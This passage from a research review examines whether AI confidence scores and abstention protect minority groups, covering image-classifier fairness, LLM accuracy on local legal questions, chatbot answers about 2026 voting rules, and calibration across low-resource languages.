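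Three groups with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1 illustrate the result:

| Mean margin | Full-coverage accuracy | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't cover the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, whose accuracy started above 50% but whose margin distributions had a longer tail of confident errors. Their accuracy first rose and then fell as the threshold increased. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it also rises for a version skewed towards confident correct answers.

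Starting above 50% isn't enough to keep up with other groups, either. Jones and colleagues prove that, when all groups start above 50%, the worst group can match the group-agnostic reference at every threshold only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error rate of the others}}{\text{error rate of the worst group}}$$

Here f(0) is the density of margins at zero, or roughly how common toss-up cases, where the model is least certain, are within a group. If the worst group has a 40% error rate and the others have 20%, toss-up cases must be at least twice as common in the worst group. Simulations with normal distributions rarely met this condition, and it becomes harder to meet as the initial accuracy gap grows.

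### Training for equal accuracy

If low full-coverage accuracy causes the trouble, raising it for the worst group should help. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up barely 1% of what the classifier tries to get right. Jones and colleagues instead tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

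$$L = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid \text{group } g]$$

The gaps between groups at full coverage became much smaller. The worst group's accuracy now rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Two MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy at very low coverage. When the researchers inspected 20 of the most confident examples from those groups, they found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset, so most of these apparent errors were probably correct answers.

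Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not for the inputs people later give the classifier. Someone must therefore know in advance which groups matter. That is feasible for four combinations of bird and background, but much harder for the subjects, places and languages on which a language model might have little training data.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) later studied, in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, how to ensure that a stricter confidence threshold never harms a group. They use a condition called sufficiency, which holds if, once we know the features that a classifier extracts from a case, the person's group gives no further information about the right label. A classifier with sufficient features can have a confidence score that is calibrated within each group, and Lee and colleagues prove that raising the threshold on such a score increases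 accuracy in every group. Their training method penalises features from which classifiers fitted to different groups would make different predictions, and it needs group labels during training.

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, turned the goal itself into a definition for systems that predict a number. Under monotonic selective risk, the average squared error in every group must fall, or at least not rise, as the system becomes stricter about uncertainty. If τ is the highest uncertainty that the system accepts and d is a group, then

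$$\mathrm{MSE}(\tau, d) \le \mathrm{MSE}(\tau', d) \quad \text{for all } d \text{ and all } \tau < \tau'$$

An ordinary model of annual medical costs failed this test. As coverage fell, its predictions improved for women, who were the majority in the data, and got worse for men. Shah and colleagues prove that sufficiency is enough to meet the definition. A weaker condition is also enough, in which the features predict the same average and spread of outcomes for every group.

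### From misleading cues to thin data

The groups that fared worst in the five datasets were usually also the smallest, so it is hard to separate the effect of a misleading cue from the effect of having few examples. In MultiNLI, however, the worst group wasn't the smallest.

A simulation by Shah and colleagues shows how a minority can lose out even without a misleading cue. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each range from 0 to 1, and the best prediction is X₁ + X₂ for everybody. The groups differ only in their noise, which has variance 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the 90% majority and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the 10% minority. As X₂ rises, outcomes therefore become harder to predict for the majority and easier for the minority.

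An uncertainty score that ignores group estimates the mixture, 0.015 + 0.1X₁ + 0.12X₂, which mostly follows the majority. When both inputs are 0, the score is 0.015, but the minority's true variance is 0.15, ten times as high. When X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1, the score is 0.135, but the minority's outcomes are perfectly predictable. A strict threshold therefore keeps many of the minority's worst predictions and discards many of its best ones. Thin data isn't enough to cause this; the minority's questions must also be hard for different reasons than the majority's, which seems plausible for local law or a minority language.

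*Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) examines scarcity more directly. It uses ImageNet-LT, a photograph collection with many training images for some kinds of object and few for others. Withholding answers whose probability fell below a fixed cutoff worked much better for the common kinds than for those with 20 or fewer training images. The paper also proves that a fixed cutoff is generally the wrong rule for achieving a low error rate averaged equally over groups. The best rule gives more weight to labels from groups that seldom get an answer, and its cutoff varies from case to case. An approximation of that rule, which needed no retraining, narrowed the gap.

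Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three vision-language models on Waterbirds. These models label a photograph by finding the text description that matches it best. The researchers did not train them further, so the 56 rare training images were not used. They ran each model once with the descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird" and once with the names of 200 species, and the species names made it more accurate. They measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two best-matching labels. When there are only two labels, this ranks photographs in the same order as softmax probability.

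| Model and descriptions | Worst-group error at about 90% coverage | At about 70% coverage | Overall error at about 90% coverage | At about 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, two labels | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP, two labels | 73.0% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| SigLIP, two labels | 51.2% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
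| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Overall error fell in all six cases. Worst-group error rose in the three where it was already above 50% and fell in the three where it was below, which is consistent with the theorem, although SigLIP's rise is small. Abstaining can also narrow the gap. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, OpenAI CLIP's error in its worst context fell from 18.0% to 6.6% over the same range of coverage, and the gap between the worst context and the average shrank from 6.6 points to 2.8.

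The result has to be applied more carefully to language models. On a two-label task, accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, so some cue must be misleading the classifier. On open questions, a threshold can still filter out wrong answers when accuracy is low. For example, when the base model guesses at unknown birthdays, its confidence is too low to clear any sensible cutoff. Its margins are also far from symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply.

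Post-trained models are more worrying because the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted would pass such a cutoff. Popular associations may also mislead these models, much as a lake in the background can lead a classifier to mistake a landbird for a waterbird, though this is only an analogy.

One direct test found that averages can hide errors in language models too. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice exams to three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. A standard method uses questions with known answers to choose a single confidence threshold, which should keep the error rate on the questions a model chooses to answer below a set limit. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47%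 of trials.

Setting a separate threshold for each group largely solved the problem on one exam for the two models that were accurate enough, but it reduced coverage by 22 to 37 points. The groups were based on topic and difficulty, not on how much training data covered them, so the study shows that a single threshold can fail a group but doesn't establish whether scarce training data is the reason.

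### Confident errors and withheld answers

A threshold can harm a group by letting wrong answers through or by withholding right ones. It harms group B in both ways. Half of the answers the group receives are wrong, and the threshold withholds 25 of its 50 right answers (50%), compared with 144 of 720 (20%) for group A.

The two harms can also occur separately. Suppose group B's scores are now perfectly calibrated, with 90% confidence on 20 questions and 40% on the other 80, and the threshold is 80%. Group B gets 20 answers, of which 18 are right. Its selective accuracy of 90% is close to group A's 94%, so comparing accuracy alone would show little difference. But the system withholds 32 of group B's 50 right answers, or 64%. Calibration within each group therefore limits confident errors, since answers above an 80% threshold are at least 80% accurate in every group, but it may leave the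 weaker group with few answers.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can widen disparities because uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. If so, the system will withhold more answers from those groups even when its confidence is accurate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 51 languages. Answers that cleared the confidence threshold were rarely wrong, but correct answers cleared it less often outside English.

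Lowering the threshold for a group can recover withheld answers if its scores rank right answers above wrong ones. With the calibrated scores, a cutoff of 35% would restore all 32 correct answers but add 48 errors. A finer ranking among those 80 questions would allow a cutoff that adds fewer errors for each correct answer restored. With the uninformative scores in the first example, half of the answers are wrong at any threshold, so changing it only affects how many people receive an answer.

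Replacing the confidence score can make coverage more even but increase error. Sahoo and colleagues measured the gap between overall coverage and coverage for the group with the fewest answers. The gap was 13.3 points for OpenAI CLIP with species names at about 80% overall coverage. Using only the score of the best-matching label cut the gap to 4.2 points but raised overall error from 9.8% to 12.2%. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points across the three models.

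Making a score less informative is also an easy way to even out coverage. Choosing which questions to answer by coin toss, for example, would give every group the same coverage on average. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the new score with the original one plus random noise. On Waterbirds with species names, error was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower with the new score than with a noisy score that had equally even coverage. On NICO++ with OpenAI CLIP, adding noise worked at least as well.

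## Does confidence track error on questions of local law?

Law is a good subject for testing confidence because the same question can have different answers in different jurisdictions. A researcher can change only the jurisdiction in a question and see whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were concerned that models that are more accurate on California law than on Wyoming law would give users a falsely uniform picture of the law. The models they tested are now outdated, but few later studies measured confidence on legal questions in as much detail.

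### Errors at three levels of US courts

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the appeals courts, and the district courts, where most cases begin). They put more than 800,000 queries about these cases to four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2), none of which could look anything up. Some questions were simple, such as who wrote the majority opinion, and others asked for the central holding. Where the researchers could check the answer against a database, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

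Errors were more common for lower courts. Asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 was always right about the Supreme Court, but it named the wrong appeals court 49% of the time and the wrong district court 83% of the time. Part of this increase comes from the number of possible answers rather than from thin data. The citation in the question reveals the level of the court, and there is one Supreme Court but 13 appeals courts and 94 district courts.

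The Supreme Court cases allow a cleaner comparison because the questions and the court stay the same while the prominence of the case changes. For three of the four models, errors dropped sharply among roughly the top tenth of cases, ranked by their place in the network of citations between decisions.

Geography was a less reliable guide to accuracy. The models did best on the appeals courts that cover California and New York, but worst on the one for Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Among the district courts, they did well on New York but also on Hawaii and Idaho, so a developer could not always tell from a state's size where the models were weak.

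### Confidence that falls too slowly

Dahl and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its main answer by drawing ten more samples and counting how many agreed with it. The pooled expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

On the easiest task, confirming that a real case exists, PaLM 2 was right more than 97% of the time for the appeals courts with an ECE of 0.18, so it must have been underconfident there. The paper describes the gap between confidence and accuracy as overconfidence in every case, which fits the figures well on harder questions but can't be true of this task.

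The paper also concludes that calibration was worse for lower courts, but its results show this clearly only for the question about which court decided a case. The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt included three sample answers. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by adding the ECE to the accuracy, which assumes the whole gap is overconfidence.

| Question | Court level | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
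|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | Supreme Court | 100% | 0.00 | 100% |
| | Appeals courts | 51% | 0.35 | 85% |
| | District courts | 17% | 0.15 | 31% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | Supreme Court | 20% | 0.45 | 66% |
| | Appeals courts | 4% | 0.36 | 40% |
| | District courts | 8% | 0.32 | 40% |

On both questions, confidence was lower for the lower courts, which gave some warning of error, but too little. At the appeals courts, GPT-4 was about 85% confident in naming the court and right only half the time. On the question about authors, nearly every answer for the lower courts was wrong. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was smaller there because confidence fell more than accuracy did.

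A model can have a small expected calibration error (ECE) even when nearly all its answers are wrong. PaLM 2 got 99.9% of district court citations wrong, yet its ECE was 0.001. Its samples almost never repeated the citation it had first given, so its confidence was close to zero and a threshold would have withheld nearly all of these errors. Rescaling Llama 2's confidence reduced its pooled ECE from 0.421 to 0.035 but left every score below about 30%, so a product with a 50% cutoff would never have shown an answer.

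Dahl and colleagues give no AUROC, so their results don't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a court level.

### Declining to give a citation

Dahl and colleagues counted a declined question as a non-error. This made little difference for most tasks, where the models rarely declined, but a large one when GPT-4 had to supply a case's citation after seeing three sample answers. The last two columns here are calculated from the published rates.

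| Court level | Declined | Wrong | Right | Wrong among citations given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 17.5% | 68.9% | 13.6% | 84% |
| Appeals courts | 52.7% | 46.8% | 0.5% | 99% |
| District courts | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% | More than 99% |

GPT-4's published error rate falls from 69% to 27% on the most obscure cases because it declined to answer more often when it lacked knowledge. This spared many users a false citation, but the few citations it still gave were nearly all invented or mistaken. Anyone who assumed that GPT-4 was sure of its remaining answers because it declined so often would have been badly misled.

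How often GPT-4 declined also depended on the prompt. When asked for a word-for-word quotation from an appeals or district court opinion, with no examples in the prompt, it declined 99.9% of the time. With three sample quotations in the prompt, it declined 36% of the time for appeals courts and 26% for district courts, and none of the quotations it produced matched the opinion. The examples showed the model the format but gave it no information about the case. A developer who adds sample answers to make a chatbot's replies tidier could, without noticing, stop it from declining when it should.

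### Everyday problems in three cities

Few people need a district court citation. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested problems closer to those people bring to chatbots. They took posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, removed terms that revealed the location, and rewrote them as 100 short scenarios, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

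The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from late 2024. Each had to answer the question, cite the exact legal provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions, checked the summaries and found errors in 45% of the replies for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

Some of these errors would not have hurt anybody. Asked about a Los Angeles landlord who had kept a tenant's deposit for 45 days, one model correctly gave the limit as 21 days but cited the wrong subsection, which the lawyers marked as a minor error. The rates of major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. The difference between cities is larger on this measure, so minor errors such as wrong subsections don't explain it.

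The type of law mattered as much as the city:

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

Replies about employment were no worse for Sydney than for Los Angeles. Employment in Australia falls largely under a national statute, the Fair Work Act, and 39% of the 33 replies that cited it contained an error. But the states set tenancy law, and all 32 replies that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained an error. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the law of a state with 8 million people than about California's, with 39 million, though they couldn't inspect the training data. Another possible explanation is that the right law is easier to find in California. The replies for Los Angeles cited only 37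 different laws, many of them large codes that cover a whole subject, compared with 78 for London and 62 for Sydney.

### Agreement among samples, city by city

Curran and colleagues ran every query ten times and assessed the most common reply. The number of identical replies, from 1 to 10, serves as a confidence score. When they grouped the replies by this number, the error rate fell as agreement rose, with a rank correlation of −0.89. By model, the correlation was −0.93 for Gemini, −0.88 for Claude and −0.60 for GPT-4o.

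Although it looks much better, that figure measures something different from the results for post-trained models on trivia, where Huang and colleagues found that agreement in meaning barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Curran and colleagues correlated at most ten group averages, and a rank correlation depends only on their order. It would be −1 whether the error rate fell steadily from 61% to 45% or from 100% to zero.

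Those first two numbers are also the error rates for Sydney and Los Angeles. Error could therefore fall as agreement rose only because the models repeated their answers more often for Los Angeles, even if agreement didn't predict errors within either city. In that case, if a tenant in Sydney got the same reply ten times, it would still have a 61% chance of being wrong.

The correlations alone can't rule this out, because Curran and colleagues report them for each model and for all cities combined, but not for each city. Differences between subjects could have the same effect, since housing questions were harder than employment questions in every city. The researchers recorded the city, subject and agreement for every reply, so the correlations within each city and subject would be easy to calculate. Until somebody does this, the result is encouraging but doesn't show that agreement would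 protect the tenant in Sydney.

The researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum and counted replies as agreeing only if they matched word for word. Two replies that stated the same rule in different words therefore counted as disagreement. A product that compared meanings could get better or worse results.

### Gemini's "no law applies"

The prompt allowed a model to reply that no written law applied. In 300 replies each, Claude did so once, GPT-4o ten times and Gemini 75 times. Gemini gave this reply about equally often for Los Angeles (25 times), London (26) and Sydney (24), but it made more errors for Sydney (63 per 100 replies) than for Los Angeles (48) or London (49).

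The researchers kept these replies in the total but did not count them as errors, which lowers Gemini's published error rate. Without them, its error rate rises to 64% in Los Angeles, 66% in London and 83% in Sydney, calculated from the published counts. Among replies that cited a law, Gemini was clearly the least accurate of the three models in Los Angeles and Sydney, although the published figures make it look about as accurate as the other two.

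The answer "no law applies" is a claim about the law rather than an abstention, so it can be wrong. A tenant who believes it may then give up a legal right. It would also have been a poor sign of doubt, because Gemini gave it equally often in all three cities even though its errors rose by about a third in Sydney.

The study can't show how actual abstention varied, because in eight cases Gemini's most common reply was a refusal and the researchers assessed its next most common reply instead. That was reasonable for a study of legal knowledge, but it left out refusals that might have protected users.

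### A real rule that doesn't apply

Legal answers can also be wrong in a way that a single confidence score doesn't show. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but it allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, as it is here. A model could be 95% confident that the rule says 30 days, be right about that, and still give this person the wrong deadline.

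Confidence about what a rule says is therefore different from confidence that the rule applies to the case. "14 days" is a correct answer to the deposit question in New York, and a model's confidence that this deadline exists may be very well justified. Its confidence that the same deadline applies in Wyoming should be lower.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking whether the legal source behind each important claim exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and is still in force. Depending on the result, a model might answer, limit its answer to certain conditions, ask for a missing fact, warn the user or decline. They tested the scheme on 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so the results don't show how existing models behave. In this test, a general refusal did poorly because it withheld information that the law supported.

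### Voting rules in 2026

More recent evidence comes mainly from tests of chatbots on voting rules before the US midterm elections. Registration deadlines and identification requirements vary by state and sometimes by county, and a voter who gets them wrong may lose the chance to vote. Current chatbots can search the web, so a model with little training data about a state can read the official page, but it may find last year's page or overlook an exception.

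*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six current models in June 2026, with web search switched on, using 15 common questions about voting in each of ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. About 12% were outdated or wrong, and most of the rest were mostly correct but left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark ranged from 61% to 66%. For the same questions in Spanish, the overall figure dropped to 55%.

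These results are better than those in the earlier legal studies, but the questions are different and probably easier. The states include well-known ones such as Texas and Pennsylvania, and de la Fuente and colleagues chose them partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Outdated information therefore probably explains more of the errors than thin training data does. For example, a fifth of DeepSeek's English answers relied on information about past elections.

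The researchers had a category for declining to respond, but the models almost never declined. Nearly every English reply was either accurate or deficient. Abstention therefore gave users almost no protection, even from the models that gave deficient answers to more than a third of the questions. The researchers asked each question only once, so their data can't show whether repeated answers would have disagreed. They also grouped hedged answers with incomplete ones, which makes it impossible to tell whether the models hedged when they were likely to be wrong.

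McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

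Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

The reported results don't include how many logistics questions the chatbots declined, so it is impossible to know whether the chatbots with fewer errors were more accurate when they answered or just answered fewer questions. GPT-4's district court citations show how much that difference can matter. NPR recorded refusals in a separate test, in which it asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts. These refusals followed a policy against endorsing candidates, so they were not abstentions.

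### Sending voters to an official source

A chatbot can also express doubt by referring the user to an authoritative source. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) measured how often ChatGPT and Google's AI search mentioned a state's official election website. When asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the site in 88% of its answers and Google in 100% of its written summaries. For other questions, the figures were 34% and 50%.

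States United attributes the difference to the fact that neither system knew the voter's address, so neither could name a polling place. The systems seldom referred voters elsewhere when they could give an answer but it was probably inadequate. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 89% of the time, the worst result for any type of question, yet almost no answer about candidates linked directly to the state's election site.

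The same study found no factual errors in 402 responses from early 2026, down from 7 to 8% a few months earlier. Some of those responses had little room for error, because Google had begun to replace its summaries of election topics with bare lists of links. This was also a kind of abstention, but Google seems to have applied it by topic rather than to doubtful answers. The change also removed good advice, since the written summaries had mentioned the state's website 56% of the time and the lists of links had no text to recommend it.

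Developers have mostly relied on similar rules for election questions. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Those figures show that the models routinely searched on this topic, but not whether they skipped searching only when they already knew the answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display information from Democracy Works, a voting nonprofit, when Americans asked about registration or polling places.

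Rules triggered by topic alone can work even if the model's confidence doesn't track its errors. But someone has to choose each topic in advance and maintain a reliable source for it. That is practical for a national election every two years, but much less so for all the deadlines landlords face in each state.

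## Does confidence track error in minority languages?

Translating a question should not change its answer, so researchers can ask a model the same question in many languages and check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Most of these tests cover low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data but can still have many speakers. Javanese, for example, has tens of millions of speakers, yet its results are among the weakest described here.

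### Eight models and more than 100 languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, gave eight small open models multiple-choice questions from two sets that people had translated. MMMLU tests school and professional knowledge in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. On MMMLU, with ECE in percentage points, the results were:

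| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 12.09 | 13.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.77 | 21.22 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Aya | 20.66 | 26.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Phi | 20.48 | 27.05 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 23.92 | 34.24 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.10 | 26.21 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.61 | 23.12 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.65 | 27.24 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

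In all eight models, confidence scores were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in other languages than in English. Calibration varied more across models. The gap in expected calibration error between English and the other languages was 18.51 points for Llama 3.1 but only 1.56 for Qwen3, and Olmo 3 was poorly calibrated in every language.

Qwen3's developers trained it on 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, which may explain why its ECE gap is smaller (1.56 points against 5.45). Qwen3 was also better at detecting errors in languages other than English, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.70. But it improved slightly more in English, so the AUROC gap didn't shrink.

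On Belebele, Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's results with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They used that share as a stand-in for Llama's training data, which Meta hasn't published. The rank correlation was −0.59 for the Brier score and 0.66 for AUROC. A lower Brier score is better, so both correlations mean that confidence tended to be more useful in languages with more text. The Brier score also reflects discrimination, so the first correlation isn't evidence about calibration alone.

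Llama's ECE on MMMLU was barely related to a language's resources. It averaged 23.0 points for low-resource languages and 21.7 for high-resource ones, and it was higher for German (25.8) than for Swahili (23.8). Yoruba had one of the lowest figures, at 8.2. The model got 27% of the Yoruba questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its average confidence was 29%. That low confidence correctly indicates that the model is more or less guessing, but with an AUROC of 0.58 it hardly helps anyone decide which answers to keep.

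### Too little confidence or too much

Llama 3.1 was generally underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language. A 50% confidence cutoff would withhold 26% of Llama's right answers in English and an average of 79% in the other languages. The same cutoff would let through many of Aya's errors, because Aya's average confidence was about 77% although it got only about half of the questions right.

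Some of Llama's underconfidence may come from the answer format. Its average confidence in Japanese was 24%. If the probabilities of the four options added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%, so the model must have given some probability to tokens that weren't among the options. Format also affects other models' averages. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, far below chance, which suggests that it mostly failed to give a valid answer. Zhou and colleagues still found a gap with English when they scored the options in two other ways.

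The direction of the error can also change with the task. On Bengali multiple-choice questions, Llama's average confidence (35%) matched its accuracy (35%). On Bengali maths problems that required written working, it got 18% right with an ECE of 69 points, which implies an average confidence of around 87%. Confidence here was the average token probability over the whole response. Once a model has written half a line of working, the next token is often easy to predict, whether or not the working is correct.

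Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked better on the maths problems, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.0 points in English and 12.6 in other languages. But on open factual questions, the same method had an ECE of 19.2 points in English and 31.7 in other languages.

### Instruction tuning in languages it never covered

*The Alignment Paradox* found that post-training greatly increases confident errors, but it tested only English. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied other languages in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They trained three base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, using data mostly in high-resource languages, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in 42 languages.

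Llama 3.1's average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.0% with one set of training data, but its ECE rose from 2.3 points to 7.3. Gemma 2, the smallest model, gained more accuracy with another set (from 32.6% to 37.2%), but its ECE rose from 5.1 points to 31.7. The clearest case is Yoruba, which was absent from the instruction data. Accuracy in Yoruba stayed the same while confidence increased, apparently because the higher confidence carried over from training in other languages.

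Tuning didn't always increase ECE. On a harder set with up to ten options and 29 languages, it lowered Mistral's ECE from 15.0 points to about 13. The training method also affects the size of the increase, since Huang and colleagues avoided most of it by training on slightly softened targets.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 was underconfident. The two teams used different tuned versions and calculated option probabilities differently, so a developer can't tell whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident in, say, Yoruba without testing the version and confidence score that their product uses.

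### Understanding the question and writing the answer

A model's confidence scores could be unreliable in a low-resource language because it misunderstands the question or because it struggles to work out an answer in that language. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, testing nine measures of uncertainty in 22 languages. They left the questions in the original language but told the models to reason in English. The measures then worked as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They conclude that the models largely understood questions in low-resource languages but had trouble generating text in them.

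They also found that token probabilities worked better for small models and stated confidence worked better for large ones. Results from small open models, including the eight that Zhou and colleagues tested, may therefore be weak evidence of how well a large model's stated percentages work.

However, models do sometimes misunderstand the question. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that wrote out its reasoning about a Swahili question before answering. The reasoning included doubts about the wording and several possible interpretations, but the final answer was confident and mentioned none of this. A user who read only the answer would have missed a useful warning.

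Giving the model the facts doesn't remove the difference between languages either. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) used questions with answers in an accompanying Wikipedia article. It found unsupported content in 2% of Qwen3-14B's English answers and 26% of its Icelandic ones. The trained classifier that checked the answers may have wrongly flagged too many in Icelandic, but the difference is large. The study didn't measure confidence.

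### Good calibration with weaker warnings

Much of the newest evidence comes from decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. A developer supplies a message and a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a complaint, and the model assigns a probability to each one. Software then acts on the top option if its probability clears a threshold. Decision models therefore test selective prediction directly, but they don't test how a chatbot words its doubts.

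In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. They found that its probabilities were well calibrated overall, but its accuracy varied greatly by language. On the Belebele reading comprehension benchmark, it got 97.2% right in English, 91.1% in the median language and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages such as Javanese, Buginese and Makassarese. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower in these languages than in Indonesian by 3.6 and 2.0 points on two sentiment sets, although the researchers had predicted it would be higher. The difference on an emotion set was too small to detect. Jev's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy.

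Fadli and colleagues also measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among the most confident answers across all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. It was higher in the regional languages on all three sets, by 0.058, 0.039 and 0.090. The researchers conclude that Jev had become worse at ranking its own errors.

The increase doesn't quite prove that, because AURC rises with the overall error rate even when the ranking stays perfect. If every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and e is the error rate, then for a large set of questions

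$$\mathrm{AURC} = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

This gives 0.02 for an error rate of 20% and 0.09 for 40%, a rise of 0.07 with no loss of ranking ability. Jev made more errors in the regional languages, and far more in some. Speakers of those languages would face more errors at a given level of coverage whatever the cause, but AURC alone can't show how much of the increase came from poorer ranking.

AUROC is a better test because it doesn't depend on the number of errors in this way. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 25 open decision models in 14 languages. It averaged 0.889 in English and 0.867 in the other languages. On the questions available in Tamil, it was 0.895 in English and 0.853 in Tamil. Confidence scores were therefore modestly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones outside English.

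Unlike Jev's confidence in the Indonesian study, these models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. For each model, Du and colleagues also set a confidence threshold at which 95% of its accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the same questions in other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
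| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

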